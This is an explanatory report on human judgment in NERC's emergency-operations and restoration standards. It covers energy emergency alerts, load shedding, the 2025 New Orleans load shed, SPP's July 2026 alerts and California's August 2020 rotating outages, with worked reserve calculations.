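# Human judgment in NERC emergency operations and system restoration standards

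## Who runs the grid in an emergency, and under which standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid of the United States and much of Canada. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The standards for emergencies are called Emergency Preparedness and Operations (EOP). In its petition for the first edition of EOP-011, NERC described the EOP standards as covering preparation for emergencies, the actions needed during them, and restoration and reporting afterwards. EOP-011 requires grid operators to have plans for a shortage of power, up to and including cutting off customers. EOP-005 and EOP-006 require them to have plans for rebuilding the grid after a blackout.

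All three leave much to the judgment of the people who write the plans and the people who carry them out. Software could take over some of that judgment or advise on it. The draft of NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) lists artificial intelligence tools among the few subjects that will take up most of the next three years of standards work.

### Frequency, reserves and deliberate cuts

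A transmission grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators and batteries must supply power at the moment customers use it. If demand exceeds supply, the difference comes from the kinetic energy of the spinning turbines and generator rotors, which slow down. Because these machines turn in step with the alternating current, its frequency falls too. North American grids run at 60 hertz (cycles per second). A reading below 60 means that demand exceeds supply or recently did, and a reading above 60 means the reverse. Every control room on the same interconnection sees nearly the same frequency.

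The fall can be quick. Its initial rate is

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the shortfall in megawatts, S the combined rating of the spinning generators, and H their inertia constant, the number of seconds for which they could supply their full rating from stored motion alone. Take an illustrative grid with 50,000 megawatts of spinning machines and an H of 4 seconds. If a 1,000-megawatt plant trips, frequency starts to drop at 0.15 hertz per second and would pass 59.5 hertz in a little over three seconds if nothing else responded. Normally something does. Motors slow and draw less power, and governors (the automatic speed controls on generators) open valves to admit more steam, gas or water. Between them they halt the fall within seconds, but at a level below 60.

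Returning frequency to 60 Hz takes extra generation, which operators hold in reserve. Contingency Reserve is spare capacity held to cover the sudden loss of a large generator or import. The balancing standard BAL-002 requires an operator to hold at least enough for the most severe single loss, and normally allows 15 minutes to recover from one. In a shortage, the operator may have to choose between using this reserve to keep everyone supplied and cutting firm load, meaning customers who have not agreed to interruption. Using the reserve leaves nothing to cover the loss of another large unit in the next hour.

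Operators may black out some customers even while spare generators stand ready, because cutting a few per cent of demand early can prevent the whole grid from collapsing. Generators have protective relays that disconnect them when frequency drops too far, because low speeds can damage turbine blades. Each disconnection deepens the shortfall and lowers frequency further, which disconnects more units. If this continues until the grid goes dead, operators must restart it from the few generating units that can start without outside power.

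Load shedding can be automatic or manual. In underfrequency load shedding (UFLS), relays open selected circuits without any human decision, the first usually between 59.3 and 59.5 hertz. Undervoltage load shedding (UVLS) does the same when voltage falls locally. In manual load shedding, an operator decides to cut load, which is slower but lets the operator choose the circuits and rotate the outage among them. FERC (2024) reports in *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards* that more than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died in the February 2021 emergency in Texas and the south-central states, which it describes as the largest controlled firm load shed in the country's history.

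### From the Reliability Coordinator to the feeder breaker

NERC assigns duties to functions, and one company may perform several of them. The Reliability Coordinator (RC) has the widest view of a region's grid and the highest operating authority over it. The Balancing Authority (BA) keeps generation and demand equal in its area. The Transmission Operator (TOP) operates the high-voltage lines in its area. A Distribution Provider runs the lower-voltage wires that reach customers, and a Generator Operator runs power plants. PJM Interconnection, which covers all or part of 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, is an RC, BA and TOP. In other regions, three organisations do this work and talk to one another by telephone. In every case, a certified System Operator on duty makes the decisions.

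Suppose a BA's forecast for the evening peak shows too little generation to serve demand and keep its reserve. Its System Operator notifies the RC, which declares an Energy Emergency Alert at one of three levels. The RC must also relay the notification to the other BAs and TOPs in its area, and to neighbouring RCs, within 30 minutes of receiving it. If purchases and voluntary reductions do not close the gap, the BA, on its own initiative or at the RC's direction, orders each TOP to cut its share of firm load, stated in megawatts. A System Operator at the TOP then opens breakers by remote control on feeders, the medium-voltage circuits that leave a substation and typically serve hundreds or thousands of customers. Where the TOP does not control those breakers, it calls the Distribution Provider, whose staff open them.

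COM-002 governs how people give and receive orders along this chain. The recipient of a spoken order repeats it back, and the issuer confirms or corrects the repetition. NERC calls such an order an Operating Instruction, a term that excludes discussion of possible options. Under IRO-001, the recipient of an RC's instruction must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, in which case the recipient must tell the RC. The TOP's operator therefore has very little room to argue about whether to cut load, but has more discretion over which feeders to open, because the order usually specifies only how much to cut.

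### What a standard contains and how it becomes law

A NERC standard is a numbered list of requirements, each with a risk rating, a description of the evidence auditors will look for, and a table of severity levels for violations. In NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (EOP-005-3), the first requirement, R1, obliges each TOP to develop and implement a restoration plan approved by its RC, and lists nine things the plan must include. Its violation risk factor, which ranks how much harm a breach could do to the grid, is "High". The matching measure, M1, lists the evidence: a dated plan, documented approval from the RC, and operator logs or voice recordings if a blackout has put the plan to use. A TOP whose approved plan lacks one of the nine parts falls in the lowest of four violation severity levels, and a TOP with no approved plan falls in the highest, "Severe".

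The violation severity levels mostly depend on whether required work is complete and on time. Under NERC's *System Restoration Coordination* (EOP-006-3), a reliability coordinator commits a "Moderate" violation if it holds one restoration drill in a year instead of two, and a "Severe" violation if it holds none, regardless of how well any drill went.

The standards get their legal force from section 215 of the Federal Power Act, under which FERC certified NERC in 2006 as the country's Electric Reliability Organization. A drafting team of industry experts writes the text, the industry votes on it, NERC's Board of Trustees adopts it, and NERC petitions FERC for approval. FERC can approve the text, send it back, or direct NERC to draft a standard on a given subject, but it cannot rewrite a standard itself. An approved standard binds the companies it applies to, and either NERC, under FERC's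 oversight, or FERC itself may enforce it.

The recent revision of the event-reporting standard, EOP-004-5, went smoothly. According to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator, it won 91.37 per cent approval in its ballot, the Board adopted it on 17 June 2026 and NERC filed its petition on 10 July. Most drafts have more difficulty, with more than four in five first ballots failing in each year since 2024, according to NERC's draft development plan. The voters include the companies that the standards will bind, which probably helps explain why so many requirements oblige a company to have a provision without specifying what the provision must achieve.

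FERC's approval does not apply in Canada, where provinces decide for themselves. In Nova Scotia, the provincial regulator approves NERC standards before they bind the province's utility, according to the papers for NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). A standard can therefore take effect on different dates on either side of the border, even though power lines cross it. EOP-011-4 took effect in the United States on 1 October 2024, while New Brunswick's energy regulator (NBEUB) gives 1 April 2025 in its list, *Reliability Standards*.

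### The three standards in force

At the end of August 2026 the current versions were EOP-011-4, EOP-005-3 and EOP-006-3. Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, a briefing from Texas RE, the regional body that monitors compliance in Texas, listed the standards with future effective dates, and none would replace these three. None of the nine projects that NERC plans to finish before it moves to a new drafting process in 2027 would revise them either. The most urgent project covers data centres and other computational loads. Its drafts, which NERC (2026) put out for comment in August, would create a new CLO family of standards and amend two standards on connecting facilities to the grid. NERC has also postponed its ten-year reviews of existing standards until the new process is in place. EOP-006-3, which the Board adopted in February 2017, reaches its tenth anniversary during that pause.

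EOP-011-4, *Emergency Operations*, covers the period before a blackout. Each TOP and each BA must have one or more Operating Plans, which are written plans for handling an emergency, and the RC must declare alerts when a BA runs short of power. FERC approved this version in February 2024 in response to the 2021 emergency, in which natural gas fuel problems were the second largest cause of generator outages. The main additions concern how to shed load without cutting off the gas that power plants burn. Each year a TOP must also identify and notify the Distribution Providers and Transmission Owners whose help it needs in an emergency, and these must develop their own load-shedding plans. Coyne gives 1 April 2027 as the compliance date for that duty and for the new rules on gas loads; most of the provisions on manual load shed have applied since October 2024.

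EOP-005-3 is the restoration standard for TOPs. It also sets duties for Generator Operators and for the Transmission Owners and Distribution Providers that a TOP's plan names. It applies when part of the grid has shut down and operators need Blackstart Resources, generating units that can start without power from the grid, to restore it. Under the standard, this phase ends when "the choice of the next Load to be restored" no longer depends on the need to control frequency or voltage.

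EOP-006-3 applies only to RCs, each of which must have a restoration plan for its whole area. The plan takes effect when operators use Blackstart Resources to re-energize a shutdown area, when neighbouring RC areas separate, or when an energized island forms. It ends when all the area's TOPs are interconnected and the area has reconnected to all of its neighbours. A TOP can therefore complete its own restoration under EOP-005 while the RC's plan is still in effect.

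### Reviewed plans and approved plans

Plans under EOP-011 are "Reliability Coordinator-reviewed", but the RC does not approve or disapprove them. Under R3, the RC has 30 days from receipt to check a submitted plan for compatibility with other plans and for risks to the wider area, and then notifies the BA or TOP of the result. If the RC finds a reliability risk, R4 requires the BA or TOP to address it and resubmit the plan by a date the RC sets.

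A TOP's restoration plan, by contrast, needs approval. EOP-006-3 also gives the RC 30 days, but requires it to approve or disapprove the plan, with stated reasons. An RC that takes more than 90 days commits a severe violation. The TOP must submit a revised plan for approval when a permanent change to the grid would alter its ability to carry out the existing one. The revision is due before a planned change is made, or within 90 days of identifying an unplanned change. The control rooms must hold the latest approved version, so operators should never work from a revision that the RC has rejected.

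The difference between reviewing a load-shed plan and approving a restoration plan matters less than it appears in one respect, because an RC that identifies a risk in a load-shed plan can force a response. But the company that wrote the plan chooses the remedy, and if the RC identifies no risk, the company's choices stand without anyone having endorsed them. The approval test for restoration plans is also narrow. Under EOP-006-3, the RC determines whether a TOP's plan is "coordinated and compatible" with the RC's plan and those of other TOPs. An RC can approve a restoration sequence that satisfies this test even if a faster one exists.

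The restoration standards require drills. EOP-006-3 requires each RC to run two restoration drills, exercises or simulations every calendar year, and to invite each TOP and Generator Operator in the plans to at least one every two years. EOP-005-3 requires those invited to take part. EOP-011-4 requires operators to plan for load shedding but not to drill it, though they may well rehearse it in their general training.

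### How the wording creates a discretionary choice

A discretionary choice is a decision that a standard requires someone to make without fixing the answer. The 30-minute limit on passing on an emergency notification involves no such choice, because the RC's compliance can be checked against a clock. A standard's silence does not create one either. EOP-011-4 sets no limit on how long one neighbourhood may stay without power, so operators are free to decide, but an auditor has no requirement to check. Discretionary choices fall between these two cases, and the drafters usually mark them with a flexible word or phrase.

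| Wording | Where it stands | What it leaves open | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as applicable" | EOP-011-4, R1 and R2 | Which of the listed elements a plan needs | TOP or BA, when writing the plan |
| "adequate" | EOP-011-4, R1, on the time a manual cut may take | The number of minutes | TOP, when writing the plan |
| "where warranted by system conditions" | EOP-011-4, R1, on using UFLS or UVLS circuits for manual cuts | When the need justifies weakening the automatic protection | System Operator, during the emergency |
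| "acceptable operating voltage and frequency limits" | EOP-005-3, R1 | The limits themselves | TOP, subject to the RC's approval |
| "coordinated and compatible" | EOP-006-3, R5 | How much friction between two plans is too much | RC, when reviewing |

The last column matters as much as the wording. A TOP's engineers can settle what "adequate" means months ahead, with studies and a second opinion, but one person on shift, with frequency already falling, has to decide whether conditions warrant cutting a circuit that the automatic relays may need ten minutes later. Much of the discretion left to the person on shift comes from how NERC defines its terms. An Operating Plan may contain operating procedures, whose steps operators should follow in order, and operating processes, which by NERC's definition, as FERC quotes it, include "steps with options that may be selected depending upon Real-time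 conditions". EOP-005-3 calls for processes, not procedures, for reconnecting restored areas, picking up the load that stabilizes the system, and handing control back to the BA.

There is a fair case for not setting a single time limit in a continental standard. A manual load cut that takes ten minutes may be fast enough for a shortage forecast since morning but too slow to help after two large plants trip together. However, the lack of a fixed limit makes enforcement harder. An auditor can establish that a plan contains a provision on timing and that the Reliability Coordinator reviewed it, but can seldom show from the text alone that the time chosen was too long, which usually becomes clear only in an emergency.

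## Declaring energy emergency alerts and ordering load shed

A Balancing Authority (BA) that runs short of power normally passes through a series of alerts before anyone cuts firm load. R2 of EOP-011-4 requires the BA to have an Operating Plan that provides, as applicable, for notifying the RC, requesting an alert, managing generators and their fuel, appealing to the public to use less, calling on customers who have agreed to interruptions, and having Transmission Operators cut firm load. R2 does not set the order of these steps or the amount of relief to expect from each.

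R6 requires the RC to declare an Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) when a BA in its area has a "potential or actual" Energy Emergency. NERC's glossary defines an Energy Emergency as a condition in which a BA has exhausted all other options and can no longer meet its expected load. Many hot afternoons could lead to an Energy Emergency, but few do. Because R6 covers potential emergencies, the RC has to decide how likely one must be before the duty applies.

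### The three alert levels

Only a reliability coordinator can declare an energy emergency alert, either on its own initiative or at the request of the balancing authority that is short of energy. Attachment 1 to the standard describes each alert level in words and gives no megawatt thresholds.

| Stage | Circumstances | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| EEA 1 | The BA has committed all available generation to firm load, firm sales and reserves, and is concerned about keeping its required Contingency Reserve | Which units count as available, and how much concern justifies an alert |
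| EEA 2 | The BA can no longer provide its expected energy requirements and has put its Operating Plan into effect, but still holds its minimum Contingency Reserve | How much the remaining measures will yield, and for how long |
| EEA 3 | The BA cannot meet its minimum Contingency Reserve requirement | Whether to cut firm load now or later, and how much |
| Termination | The BA can again meet its load and its Operating Reserve requirements | Whether the recovery will last |

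The RC may declare whatever alert level the situation requires and "need not proceed through the alerts sequentially". The rule makes sense because a BA that loses two large plants within a minute is at level 3 before anyone could declare level 1. It also means the RC determines how much warning everyone else receives.

Before the BA requests an EEA 3, it must use all available resources, including every generating unit that can be on line "in the time frame of the Emergency" and whatever demand reductions its customer agreements allow. Which resources are available depends on when the operator acts. For a shortage at 6 p.m., a gas plant that needs six hours to start is available at noon but not at 5:30, so a BA that acts late can satisfy the rule with fewer units running than one that acts early. Customer agreements often limit the number of calls or the hours per call, so an operator who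 uses them at 4 p.m. may have no reductions left for the evening peak.

A declaration also has practical effects. At EEA 2 the RC looks for transmission lines that crews could return to service, and other RCs with spare resources in their areas coordinate with it. At EEA 3 the RC also evaluates whether to relax limits on transmission lines so that more power can reach the BA. To relax a limit, it needs the agreement of the Transmission Operator whose equipment would be affected, and the BA must first do whatever is necessary to remove undue risk to the rest of the grid, which may include shedding load. Attachment 1 does not make load shedding automatic at EEA 3, even though that level is headed "Firm Load interruption is imminent or in progress".

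During EEA 2 and EEA 3, the BA must update its RC at least every hour. To end the alert, the BA must be able to meet its Operating Reserve requirement, which is broader than Contingency Reserve because it also covers forecast errors and minute-to-minute changes in demand. This makes ending the alert harder than avoiding EEA 3, and gives some protection against an operator ending it too soon.

The BA reports the shortage and the RC declares the alert, so in theory each checks the other. Where one company holds both roles, as PJM and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) do, colleagues in the same organisation make both judgments.

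### Cutting load now or keeping it armed

An illustrative BA has 52,000 MW of available supply, a Contingency Reserve requirement of 2,000 MW, and 800 MW of demand response from customers who have agreed to use less power when called.

| Load before demand response | Spare supply | Spare supply after demand response | Compared with the 2,000 MW requirement | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,500 MW | 2,500 MW | not yet called | 500 MW above | EEA 1 |
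| 50,800 MW | 1,200 MW | 2,000 MW | exactly met | EEA 2 |
| 51,500 MW | 500 MW | 1,300 MW | 700 MW below | EEA 3 |

At 49,500 MW the BA still has everything it needs. Whether it asks for an EEA 1 depends on what its operators expect next, and a 1 per cent error in the load forecast (495 MW) would use up almost the whole surplus. At 50,800 MW the BA can serve all its load only by using some of its reserve. Operators would normally treat this as an EEA 2 once they call the demand response, although a literal reader might object that the BA has not yet failed to provide its energy requirements.

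At 51,500 MW the BA is at EEA 3, and every customer who has not agreed to a reduction still has power. Generation exceeds demand by 1,300 MW. The System Operator can immediately cut 700 MW of firm load to restore the full reserve in generation. Alternatively, the operator can keep those customers connected and arm the cut, which means the Transmission Operators choose their feeders, assign their staff and stand ready to open the breakers if a large unit trips.

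Under NERC's glossary, a BA may count its readiness to reduce firm demand ("armed" load) towards restoring its Contingency Reserve if and only if the RC has declared an EEA for it and it is using its reserve in accordance with its emergency Operating Plan. The BA in the example can therefore count 1,300 MW of generation and 700 MW of armed load as its 2,000 MW if its plan provides for this. Taken literally, the definition counts armed load at any EEA level, so the BA could argue that it has met its reserve requirement and belongs at EEA 2. An older reserve rule, evidently the one for the western grid, avoids this problem by counting ordinary load only after the RC has declared that its interruption is "imminent or in progress". NERC quoted the rule in the drafting papers for its emergency operations project. The sensible course is to set the alert level first, without counting the armed load,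 and then decide how to cover the gap.

If the largest unit, of 2,000 MW, trips, supply falls to 50,000 MW. The BA can then serve 50,000 MW of load with 700 MW of customers disconnected, whether it cut that load early or only armed it. Cutting early disconnects those customers for the whole shortage, while arming disconnects them only if the unit trips. Suppose the shortage lasts three hours and the chance of such a trip during that time is 2 per cent. Cutting now leaves 2,100 MWh of demand unserved. Arming leaves 21 MWh unserved on average, because a trip, if it comes, will on average come halfway through.

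The case for cutting early therefore depends on the chance that the armed cut comes too late. If that happened one time in twenty, the probability of a trip followed by a late cut would be one in a thousand. Cutting early would then be worthwhile only if a late cut led to the loss of more than about 2.1 million MWh, which is about 42 hours of total blackout for an area of 50,000 MW. A missing 700 MW would be unlikely to cause that much loss for a BA with strong ties to neighbours with power to spare. But if the chance of a trip is 10 per cent, which is plausible for old plants on the fourth day of a heat wave, the threshold falls to about 400,000 MWh, or eight hours of blackout. A loss of that size becomes plausible if the neighbours are short of power as well.

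EOP-011-4 does not require anybody to estimate these probabilities, and the operator on shift rarely has good figures for either. The size of the armed cut also matters, because armed load can serve as reserve only if it comes off within the balancing standard's usual 15 minutes. At 5 MW a feeder, cutting 700 MW means opening 140 feeders. If load before demand response rose to 52,500 MW, only 300 MW of spare generation would remain and the armed share would be 1,700 MW, or 340 feeders. The glossary sets no upper limit on that share. The operator must actually cut some load long before the spare generation reaches zero, since the BA needs generation available to follow ordinary changes in demand.

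California's grid operator cut load in August 2020 to protect its reserves, while the Texas operator cut load in February 2021 to try to stop a fall in frequency.

### Transmission emergencies and the New Orleans load shed

Operators usually have hours of warning before an energy shortage, but a transmission emergency may leave them minutes. Transmission emergencies arise when a line or transformer is carrying too much power, or would be if another one failed. R1 of EOP-011-4, which has no alert levels, requires the Transmission Operator's plan to include, as applicable, recalling equipment from maintenance, switching lines to redirect the flow, asking for a different mix of generators, and manual load shedding that operators can carry out in time.

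An Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit (IROL) is a grid limit that, if exceeded, could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading outages. Operators may exceed each IROL only for a set maximum time, which can never be longer than 30 minutes.

On Sunday 25 May 2025 the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), the RC for a region from Louisiana to Manitoba, faced such a limit near New Orleans. According to MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a presentation to Louisiana's utility regulator, a study at 4:00 p.m. showed that losing the 500-kilovolt Franklin–McKnight line would create an IROL condition on a smaller line from Barker Corner to Bogalusa. At 4:21 MISO ordered Entergy, the main utility in the area, to shed 500 MW. At 4:30 it ordered another utility, Cleco, to shed 100 MW in St. Tammany Parish, across Lake Pontchartrain from New Orleans.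 It ended the emergency at 8 p.m.

No energy emergency alerts (EEAs) preceded the Memorial Day weekend power cuts. MISO told the regulator that the event was not an EEA and that outages might have cascaded without the cuts. According to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025), MISO's chief customer officer, Todd Hillman, told the New Orleans City Council that there was enough power elsewhere on the system. Operators could not deliver it to the city, and about 100,000 customers lost power.

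Location matters more in such an emergency than in a general shortage. When a whole BA lacks energy, cutting a megawatt in one town helps about as much as cutting it in another. Near New Orleans, only cutting load on the receiving side of the overloaded path could relieve it, so MISO had to specify where to cut as well as how much. MISO also could not realistically have kept the load connected and prepared to cut it only if the 500 kV line tripped, because the smaller line might then have overloaded and tripped before anyone could open the feeders.

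The RC had little discretion over whether to act but more over when. MISO measures its 30 minutes from the moment it identifies the violation. By that measure, the first order came after 21 minutes, which left Entergy nine minutes to drop 500 MW, and the order to Cleco went out at the deadline. Axios instead describes the limit as 30 minutes for the utilities to make their cuts. The difference matters to auditors and to the people at the breakers. MISO's operators may have used the 21 minutes well if they were looking for a remedy that kept customers connected, but whoever carries out a later order has to rush.

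Earlier decisions had left fewer options. Four generating units, totalling 2,654 MW, had been out since March for planned work that MISO had approved. A tornado in March had taken out one of the four major lines into the area. Eight more units, totalling 3,867 MW, were out unexpectedly, six of them since 21 May, and others were running a combined 1,100 MW below full capacity. R1's first remedy, recalling equipment from maintenance, is useful days ahead but nearly useless at 4 p.m., because crews cannot reassemble a power plant in half an hour. The decision that might have prevented the customer outage was probably the one about which plants could be offline at the end of May.

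The lack of a public warning is harder to excuse. MISO says transmission emergencies happen too quickly for public declarations, which is true of the load-shed order but not of the strain that led to it. MISO had been discussing difficult conditions with its members since Friday 23 May, and Axios reported that the utilities knew of them at least 48 hours ahead. An appeal on Sunday afternoon to use less air conditioning might have removed part of the 600 MW. R2 lists public appeals among the elements of a BA's plan, and although R1 does not list them for a Transmission Operator's plan, it does not forbid them. MISO later told the regulator that it was reviewing whether to borrow from its procedures for capacity shortages.

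In *A message to customers in South Louisiana*, Entergy conceded that it had not carried out the outage satisfactorily. It also said that MISO orders cuts when demand could exceed the power being generated, which describes an energy shortage, not what had happened. In its after-action report, Entergy (2025) examined its two Louisiana utilities and Entergy Services, the affiliate that carried out MISO's direction. It credited employees with preventing further cuts or cascading outages under difficult conditions. Entergy was assessing its own staff, though MISO also held that the cuts averted a possible cascade. Entergy also had to choose which feeders to cut, as happens in every manual load shed.

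### SPP's alerts in July 2026

SPP went through the full range of energy alerts in a single afternoon the following summer. It had extended its operations into the western grid on 1 April 2026. *A Near-Blackout in Southwest Power Pool West* (Energy Bad Boys, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to wind and solar power, puts the western area's expected summer peak at 5,251 MW, against 57,245 MW in the east. Citing data from the tracking service GridStatus, it attributes the trouble on Monday 20 July to high demand, very low wind, reduced solar output and the failure of a 250 MW coal unit. A unit of that size equals nearly 5 per cent of the western area's expected peak, compared with about half of one per cent in the illustrative BA above.

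The day before, SPP had put the area under a conservative operations advisory, its own warning short of an EEA. On Monday evening it issued a level 3 alert at about 6 p.m. Eastern time and lowered it a couple of hours later (McLaughlin 2026, *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts*, Reuters). *Friday we Ducked a Bullet... barely* (liberalandlovingit 2026), a personal newsletter, gives a more detailed timeline, with an EEA 1 at 4:38 p.m. Central time followed 29 minutes later by an EEA 3, and no EEA 2 in between. The newsletter mixes up its time zones further on, but its time for the EEA 3 agrees with Reuters, and the federal order discussed below lists alerts at levels 3 and 2 for that day.

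If the timeline is right, SPP skipped an alert level, as it was free to do, and the area went from concern about reserves to a lack of them within 30 minutes, half the reporting interval. By McLaughlin's account, the level 3 alert meant that SPP was using some or all of its operating reserves to serve demand and that rolling blackouts were possible. SPP did not cut firm load, which is close to the option of keeping customers connected while standing ready to cut. Nothing else failed during those two hours, so the choice did no harm. That outcome is only weak evidence that the choice was right, because a further loss was always less likely than not.

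On Friday 24 July SPP lost imports from neighbouring grids without warning, and reserves in the western area again became very thin. SPP avoided outages that day by asking the public to conserve electricity, according to the news report *US orders more power resources for Western electric grid*. Energy Bad Boys had credited a large inflow of imports with preventing blackouts on Monday, but by Friday neighbouring grids were as hot as SPP's and had little power to sell. An EEA 2 depends on other grids having energy to spare, and a heat wave covering several states can leave them all short on the same afternoon.

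### Customers' backup generators as a last resort

On 20 July, SPP also requested an emergency order under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Secretary of Energy order the generation or delivery of electricity even where this conflicts with environmental rules. *DOE Order No. 202-26-36* (Department of Energy, 2026) allowed SPP to run listed power plants as needed for reliability and to direct customers' backup generators to operate "as a last resort", either before declaring an EEA 3 or during one. The order took effect at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time, hours after the level 3 alert, and expired a day later.

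A longer order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-37 Regarding Specified and Backup Generation Resources* (2026), followed on 26 July for both of SPP's areas and ran until 3 August. It mentions SPP's request to use generators and batteries at data centres and other large industrial and commercial sites. Both orders exclude backup power that serves critical needs, such as hospitals, 911 call centres, water treatment, defence sites and natural gas pipelines. SPP had to report daily to the department which units had run under the order. OKDIARIO's *The US just placed 17 states under emergency order to stop blackouts* reports that the department then extended the order to 10 August for the western area alone.

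In the worked example, 700 MW of backup generation would close the gap at 51,500 MW. The BA would hold 2,000 MW in reserve and would not need to cut firm load or arm a cut. Most backup generators supply only their owner's site, so running them reduces demand on the grid, which has the same effect on the operator's calculation as adding supply.

SPP still decides when to use the backup generators. The orders require owners to run them once SPP directs it, and T&D World's *DOE Issues Emergency Order to Bolster Southwest Power Pool Reliability* (2026) reports SPP's explanation that nobody had to start immediately. But the orders don't fit well with EOP-011-4. They treat "before declaring an EEA 3" as meaning "before firm load interruption", although SPP had just spent part of an evening at EEA 3 without interrupting anyone. Attachment 1 also requires a BA to use all available resources before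 it requests an EEA 3. If a backup generator that SPP may lawfully call counts as available, SPP has to call it before making that request; otherwise, SPP may wait until it is about to interrupt firm load. The orders authorise both and leave the choice to SPP.

The size of the resource is also uncertain. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026) estimates that more than 35 GW of backup generation stands unused nationwide. An operator in Colorado or Wyoming needs to know how much of it is local, which owners will answer the phone, how quickly their machines will start and how long their fuel will last. For ordinary power plants, such questions are settled through tests and contracts, but these generators are outside that system, and the orders bar SPP from treating them as capacity. The phrase "last resort" makes the difficulty worse because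 it encourages the operator to wait, while unfamiliar machines with many different owners need an early call. On 20 July, an SPP operator who had waited from the EEA 1 until the EEA 3 was imminent would have had less than half an hour to reach the owners.

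## California, August 2020: cutting load to protect reserves

On the evenings of 14 and 15 August 2020, operators in California cut power to hundreds of thousands of customers because reserves had fallen below the required minimum, even though supply still covered demand. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) made the decision as the Balancing Authority for about 80 per cent of the state's demand and a small part of Nevada.

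CAISO reconstructed both evenings with the state's utilities regulator (CPUC) and its energy commission (CEC). CAISO, CPUC and CEC's *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) attributes the load cuts to a heat wave more severe than planners had allowed for, too little dependable supply in the early evening, and flaws in the day-ahead market. The final analysis, announced in CAISO, CPUC and CEC's *CAISO, CPUC, CEC Issue Final Report* (2021), gave the same three causes.

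### Friday 14 August

CAISO had two days' warning. On Wednesday it told generators and transmission operators to avoid work that might take equipment out of service, and on Thursday it asked the public to save electricity from 3 to 10 p.m. on Friday. The heat covered the whole West, so California's neighbours needed much of the power it usually imports.

The western reserve rule requires a Balancing Authority to hold reserves equal to its most severe single loss or to 3 per cent of its load plus 3 per cent of its generation, whichever is larger. For CAISO that generally means about 6 per cent of load. Its largest single loss is usually the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant or the Pacific DC Intertie, a line that brings in power from the Pacific Northwest.

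| Time | Supply and reserves | What CAISO did |
|---|---|---|
| 11:51 a.m. | Forecast shows a possible reserve shortage from 5 to 9 p.m. | Issued a Warning and asked for more supply bids |
| 2:57 p.m. | A gas plant at Blythe trips while producing 475 MW | Used Contingency Reserve to replace it |
| 3:25 p.m. | Generators alone struggle to provide the 6 per cent reserve | Declared Stage 2 and began counting about 500 MW of firm load as reserve |
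| 4:56 p.m. | Demand peaks at 46,802 MW | By 5:00, called on about 800 MW of emergency demand response |
| 6:30 p.m. | Solar output is falling fast and no demand response remains | Raised the firm load counted as reserve to 1,000 MW |
| 6:38 p.m. | Reserve is below the minimum and all generation is on line | Declared Stage 3 and ordered two cuts of 500 MW each |
| 7:40 p.m. | Supply covers load and reserve again | Began reconnecting customers |
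| 8:38 p.m. | Conditions keep improving | Returned to Stage 2, which it ended at 9:00 |

The numbered stages were CAISO's own terms. Stage 1 meant that a reserve shortfall existed or was forecast, and the tests for Stages 2 and 3 were nearly the same as those for EEA 2 and EEA 3.

The cut came almost two hours after demand peaked, because the sun was setting. Between 4:56 and 6:51 p.m. wind and solar output fell by 5,431 MW, while air conditioners kept demand high into the evening. On both days the outages began within minutes of the peak in "net demand", CAISO's term for demand minus wind and solar output.

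Operators also had to decide when to call emergency demand response, which CAISO may use only after issuing at least a Warning. Some of these programmes can be called only once a day, for no more than six hours, and customers have 40 minutes to respond in full. On Friday CAISO made the programmes available at 3:20 p.m. but waited until about 5:00 to call them.

### Saturday 15 August

Storm clouds cut solar output by more than 1,900 MW between 2 and 3 p.m., and this time CAISO called 891 MW of emergency demand response at once. Wind output then fell by 1,200 MW in the hour before 6:12 p.m. A minute later, the Panoche plant in Fresno County dropped from 394 to 146 MW because its scheduling company had sent it a wrong instruction.

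CAISO declared Stage 2 at 6:16 and Stage 3 at 6:28, when it ordered 500 MW of load cut. By 6:48 wind output had risen by more than 500 MW, and CAISO ordered all the load restored.

### What the utilities cut

CAISO divides such an order among utilities in proportion to their load. Three investor-owned companies, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison (SCE) and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), reported these cuts:

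| Utility | 14 August | Time out | 15 August | Time out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 588 MW, 300,600 customers | about 150 min | 459 MW, 234,000 customers | about 90 min |
| SCE | 400 MW, 132,000 customers | 63 min | 200 MW, 70,000 customers | 8 min |
| SDG&E | 84 MW, 59,000 customers | 15–60 min | 39 MW, 17,000 customers | 15–60 min |
| Total | 1,072 MW, 491,600 customers | | 698 MW, 321,000 customers | |

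On Saturday the utilities cut 40 per cent more load than CAISO had ordered. CAISO did not pass that order to the municipal utilities because the emergency ended first. It did send them Friday's order, but those that the three bodies had contacted by October said they had cut nothing on either day.

PG&E's customers waited longest for power because the company had less than ten minutes' notice, too little for its normal rotating-outage procedure. It used a different procedure that required field crews to restore circuits by hand. If all 459 MW stayed off for the full 90 minutes on Saturday, PG&E's customers alone went without about 690 MWh, compared with about 170 MWh for the whole order of 500 MW for 20 minutes.

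The short notice on Friday is hard to explain, since CAISO had been working with PG&E for hours to identify load that the company could cut within ten minutes. That preparation evidently did not cover reconnecting customers quickly.

### The case for cutting

Until 6:38 p.m. on Friday, CAISO kept customers connected and counted the load it was ready to disconnect as reserve, which the previous section called arming the cut. CAISO says it stopped because armed load can replace only non-spinning reserve. That reserve must be available within ten minutes, and load that an operator can disconnect in that time may count towards it. Spinning reserve comes from generators that are already running and raise their output automatically within seconds. By 6:30 armed load made up about 40 per cent of the roughly 2,500 MW of reserve CAISO needed, and CAISO was short of spinning reserve.

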